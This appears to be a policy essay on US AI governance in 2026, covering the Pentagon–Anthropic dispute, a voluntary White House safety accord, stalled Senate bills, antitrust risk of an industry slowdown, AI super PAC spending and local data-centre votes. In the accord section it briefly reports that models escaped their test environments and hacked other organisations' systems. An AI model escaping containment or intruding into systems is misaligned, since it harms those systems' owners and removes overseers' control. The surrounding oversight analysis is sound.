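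Even a victory for Anthropic may come too late to restore the old relationship. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. Yet the government never entirely stopped dealing with the company. In April, according to news reports that Anthropic gave to the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use its newer model, Mythos.

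### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Elected governments should command their own weapons. Voters can't remove Amodei, and if every supplier added its own conditions, the rules of war would depend partly on companies' terms of service. But a supplier may refuse work that it thinks is unlawful or unsafe, much as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge. Anthropic had tested Claude, so it had reason to know where the model failed.

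Ordinary contracting usually respects both principles, because the supplier can decline and the government can buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help the department switch, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. The principles conflict if the government can't find another supplier, or if it punishes a refusal with more than the loss of the contract. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so the first conflict didn't arise. If only one company could supply something the country urgently needed, the argument for compelling that company would be much stronger.

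The dispute is also a small test of the idea that a ruler who replaces people with machines will depend on whoever makes the machines. The Pentagon lost some months of work when Anthropic refused, but the military still had AI because other companies were willing to supply it. A supplier that refuses on principle restrains a government only if most of the capable suppliers do the same, just as a soldier's refusal doesn't stop an order that the next soldier will carry out.

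Company terms are a fragile protection. Anthropic had already loosened most of its restrictions, and it could have dropped the last two without public approval. A statute specifying which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons were allowed would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used. Until Congress passes one, "all lawful uses" will include anything that lawmakers haven't yet anticipated and forbidden.

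### General rules and personal deals

North, Wallis and Weingast's theory suggests asking whether each arrangement followed a general rule, whether a rival could get the same terms, and who could undo it.

| Arrangement | How the government set the terms | Could a rival get the same terms? | Who could reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of chip sales to China, August 2025 | Private talks, with no published rule | AMD and Nvidia had the same rate, but other companies had no procedure to follow | Congress or the president; a court only if someone with a right to sue did so |
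| 25% chip tariff, January 2026 | A published order under a 1962 law | Yes, for any chip that fits the description | Congress, the president, or a court if an importer sues |
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | A contract with one company | Not on Intel's exact terms | The government could sell the shares; Congress could forbid new stakes |
| Seven smaller stakes, July 2026 | Separate awards with a common condition | Only by winning an award | Either side before a final contract; Congress could forbid new stakes |
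| "Any lawful use" clause, January 2026 | A rule for all the department's AI contracts | Yes | The secretary or Congress |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | A decision about one company | Any supplier that refused might face it | Courts, which have so far set aside one designation and upheld the other |

The "any lawful use" clause is among the most general rules in the table, and a defender of the Pentagon can fairly say that it treated suppliers alike until Anthropic asked for an exception. But suppliers couldn't have learned from the January order that refusing the clause could put them on a list meant for saboteurs.

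The January tariff shows that an administration can turn a private deal into a public rule within months. It could do the same for equity stakes by publishing one formula for every company that takes a subsidy, and Congress could require it to. Congress has had a smaller part in the dispute with Anthropic. The 2010 law requires the secretary to notify congressional committees of a designation and explain it. Hegseth sent the letters but didn't describe in them what milder measures he had considered.

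None of this makes the United States a limited access order. Companies can still enter the AI industry without the president's permission, and Anthropic kept criticising the government while suing it, and won in one court. But courts examine only the disputes that someone brings to them. Anthropic's lawsuit made public Michael's emails and the four-page memorandum behind the designation. Nvidia and the government had both agreed to the 15% share, so neither had a reason to ask a judge whether it was legal.

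## The White House accord and the 2026 elections

The federal government had bargained over chips and contracts mostly with one company at a time. In autumn 2026 it began to bargain over the safety of AI models, and President Trump dealt with the leading companies together. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers. Several senators wanted to respond with a law, but Trump preferred a promise from the companies. Six companies made him one on September 29, five weeks before the congressional elections.

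### What the companies promised

The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control.

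- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- **Internal checks.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
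- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Listed American companies already have their accounts checked in a similar way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, requires them to have an audit committee of independent directors. Under that law, executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. The accord, by contrast, has no penalties, enforcer or deadlines. The companies in the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves room for later "laws or regulations".

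Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". If it does work like a constitution, Weingast's reasoning implies that it would hold only if people could see when a company broke it. The promise about hacking partly meets this test, because the owner of a hacked system may notice and complain. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had properly monitored a model during training.

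### The case for self-policing, and the case against

The administration believes that the companies can govern themselves and that rules would slow them down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to stifle the technology. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

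A better argument for the accord than either man gave is that companies can act faster than Congress. A company can hire an auditor within weeks, while Congress took nearly twenty years to pass its first railway law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on AI in Congress two weeks before the signing. Any future law would also have to rely on controls inside the companies, so building them now wouldn't be wasted effort.

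Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee could help in a case like that only if its directors were willing to overrule the executives.

When a promise carries no penalty, a company's main reason to keep it is the risk of embarrassment. Suppose a company could save $200 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model sooner, but would lose $1 billion in business if it were exposed. As with the European Union's fines, the company will run the tests only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. The accord does little to raise that chance, because the auditors report to the company's own directors rather than to a regulator or the public.

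Auditors may also be too lenient with the companies that hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Whether an AI model behaves as intended is much harder to measure than smoke, so auditors would probably have more room to favor an AI company.

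### How companies kept their promises of 2023

President Joe Biden's administration had obtained similar promises from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed them in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments, which included outside testing and public reporting, into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met the criteria.

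OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they don't prove that the companies broke their promises. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, since a description could help a thief. But outsiders couldn't tell which companies were careful. The new accord has the same weakness. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had also made the earlier promises; xAI had not.

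The earlier promises led to a firmer measure in October 2023, when Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump followed the new accord with a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Officials this senior could put a lot of pressure on a company that ignored its promises. They could also apply that pressure selectively, since the accord doesn't specify the consequences of falling short.

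### The bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Any one senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the attempt doesn't show how many senators supported it.

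A different bill that Warner wrote in July shows what compulsory review might involve. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a company would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer security advice but couldn't forbid the release. A company that failed to give access would get a week's notice to withdraw the model and hand it over, and would then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day if it didn't.

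The agency would easily notice if a company failed to submit a model, so the fine wouldn't need to be enormous to deter companies. But the $100,000 minimum is only 1% of a day's income from a model that earns $10 million a day. Unless courts imposed fines well above the minimum, a company in a close race might prefer to pay.

The July bill would also set up a board of officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies, to work out which capabilities are dangerous. The board would have to publish its members' financial interests, but it could meet in private to discuss classified or commercially sensitive information. Some secrecy is unavoidable when discussing how to attack a power grid, but secrecy can also easily hide a regulator's failures, as Congress's atomic energy committee showed.

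Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* traces their effort largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that a race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the senators might introduce the bill within a week.

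Their draft would legally require companies to take reasonable steps against harm, known as a duty of care. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress in January (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

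Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Supporters of regulation were therefore divided among several bills, and opponents only had to prevent a vote.

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the evaluators who tested models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would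 rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough".

Anthropic supports slowing down, so it is odd that the company offered a weaker bill than Congress was already considering. It may have wanted a bill that Republicans could accept or rules that it could easily comply with, and the draft is consistent with both explanations.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a new federal department. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

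| Proposal | Main power over the companies | Where it stood by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None in law; auditors and directors check the companies' promises | Signed on September 29 |
| Warner's review bill | Compulsory review of frontier models | Cruz blocked quick passage on September 29; Warner promised to keep trying |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled before the election |
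| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September, not law |

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Companies might also slow down together without waiting for Congress. The legislators behind AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked them to do this. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, proposes an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up.

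American antitrust law makes such a pact risky. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

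The subscribers have a difficult case, because courts don't normally infer an agreement just from competitors saying or doing similar things. The subscribers would need facts that point to an actual deal. But their theory has some merit, because customers can lose when the main suppliers of a product agree to hold back a better version, even if the suppliers have a good reason.

Eleven days later, the same companies promised in the accord to meet regularly about safety. Competitors can usually set technical standards together without breaking the law, but an agreement to delay new models would carry much more legal risk. Trump's approval wouldn't protect them from private lawsuits, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval by officials gives no immunity from antitrust law. Congress could grant an exemption, but most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of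 Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law requiring every company to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with one another. It would also let voters judge the terms. The legal obstacle to a private slowdown is therefore a reason for Congress to act, though until Congress does, the companies can safely do little together.

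### Counting the AI money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Public First supports stronger safeguards, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the group's political arm.

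Published totals for this spending differ enormously. Terpstra's *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) indicated the rough scale at the end of September. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) examined federal records in more detail, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The largest figure comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

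| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | $250 million |
| Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| The part of that $50.7 million spent on one New York primary | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election up to October 26 | $7.4 million |

The two networks' primary spending and Leading the Future's general-election spending total $58.1 million, less than a quarter of the largest figure. Much of the difference is probably cryptocurrency money. The smaller total also leaves out Public First's general-election spending, anything spent in the last week of the campaign, and anything spent by other AI groups.

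Totals can also vary with what researchers count as spending. A super PAC reports what it spends directly for or against a candidate, but it also pays staff and gives money to other groups. Adding up the spending of every committee in a network may count transferred money twice. Sledge found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Whether or not it did, voters will find it harder to learn what a campaign bought if its payments go to an unfamiliar company.

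### What the money won

By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. White found that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency and AI groups won every safe race, but most of the groups' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups supported also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

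A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats. Suppose it gives $100,000 to each of 40 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and $3 million to each of 10 candidates in close races, of whom three win. It can advertise that 86% of its candidates won, even though its candidates won only 30% of the close races and 38% of its money went to winners.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the state AI safety laws, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, over 40% of their primary spending, with some of the money supporting Bores and some opposing him. Leading the Future opposed him and could count his loss as a win, but the result may prove little, because money was spent on both sides and the winner, Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, was a strong candidate anyway.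 Bores said that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

Research on campaigns suggests that money should matter more in a primary like that than in a general election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans choose in general elections is zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, but primary voters can't use the party label to choose, so advertisements are more likely to persuade them.

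The Republican losses in November aren't clear evidence of anger about AI either. An AP-NORC poll before the election found that only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living. Approval that low could have made many Republicans lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Exit polls that asked about AI would help, but they can only record what voters believe influenced them.

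Political spending may benefit donors even when their candidates lose. For an experiment in Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew they would meet donors. A legislator who has watched a super PAC spend millions against Bores may also decide to leave AI alone, and that decision would not show up in election results.

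Campaign spending probably didn't decide who controls Congress, but it may still have affected what Congress is willing to do. The bills had stalled before the November elections. Trump opposed regulation and senators couldn't agree on the terms, which would be enough to explain the delay without any spending. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare how legislators acted before and after a group spent money in their own race or a similar one.

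### The votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say over the data centres that run AI. On November 3 they decided 41 local measures in ten states to restrict them, by CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

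These places don't represent the country. People mostly put a measure on the ballot where a project has already annoyed them, and towns that wanted the tax revenue had no reason to hold a vote. Even so, a record like this would alarm almost any industry.

The results also bear on the argument that AI will let elites do without the public. An AI company may need fewer workers, but it still needs land, water and electricity, and the people who live nearby can refuse to provide them. This gives them bargaining power that doesn't depend on their labour. That power is limited because the company can try the next town, but it will be stronger if most towns refuse, or if states refuse on their behalf.

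### Elites, voters and a divided industry

The accord was an almost pure example of an elite bargain. A president and six executives agreed on terms that no legislature had debated. Trump could say he had dealt with AI safety, and the companies avoided new legal duties, at least for the moment. The bargain is weak, though, because a company that broke it would lose little and the others would have no obvious way to respond.

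Outside the White House, the same companies were competing openly. Anthropic gave money to one side in the elections, while an OpenAI executive backed the other. This is closer to an open access order. The public could see much of the dispute, partly because Politico obtained a draft that Anthropic had meant to keep private. But most of the people with a real say over federal rules were still senators, officials and executives, and voters decided directly only about the data centres.

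The split among the companies weakens their position with Congress. A legislator who doubts one company's claim that a safety test is impossible can ask its rival. OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately to act, and Anthropic wanted more than the accord, so the industry couldn't credibly argue that any law would ruin it. German princes gained similar bargaining power when Protestant theologians gave them an alternative to the Catholic Church.

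A divided industry is easier to regulate, but it is also easier for a single official, such as the president, to intimidate. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, each company has reason to fear that the government will punish it and reward a rival, so it may accept a weak accord and object only mildly.

The companies disagree less about whether federal law should override state law. Leading the Future wants national rules in place of state ones, and both Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would override at least some state laws. A single national rule has advantages, since a company can't easily train a different model for each state. But California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI while Congress has not, and their legislatures had no part in the White House accord. If Congress replaced their laws with something weaker, the public would lose the strongest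 binding rules it has won so far.

States also have leverage over the companies because they regulate electricity suppliers and can overrule or support towns that reject a data centre. A state legislature could demand safety reports in return for power and land, much as Senator Anderson bargained with the nuclear industry. A federal law that overrode the states could remove that option, depending on its wording.
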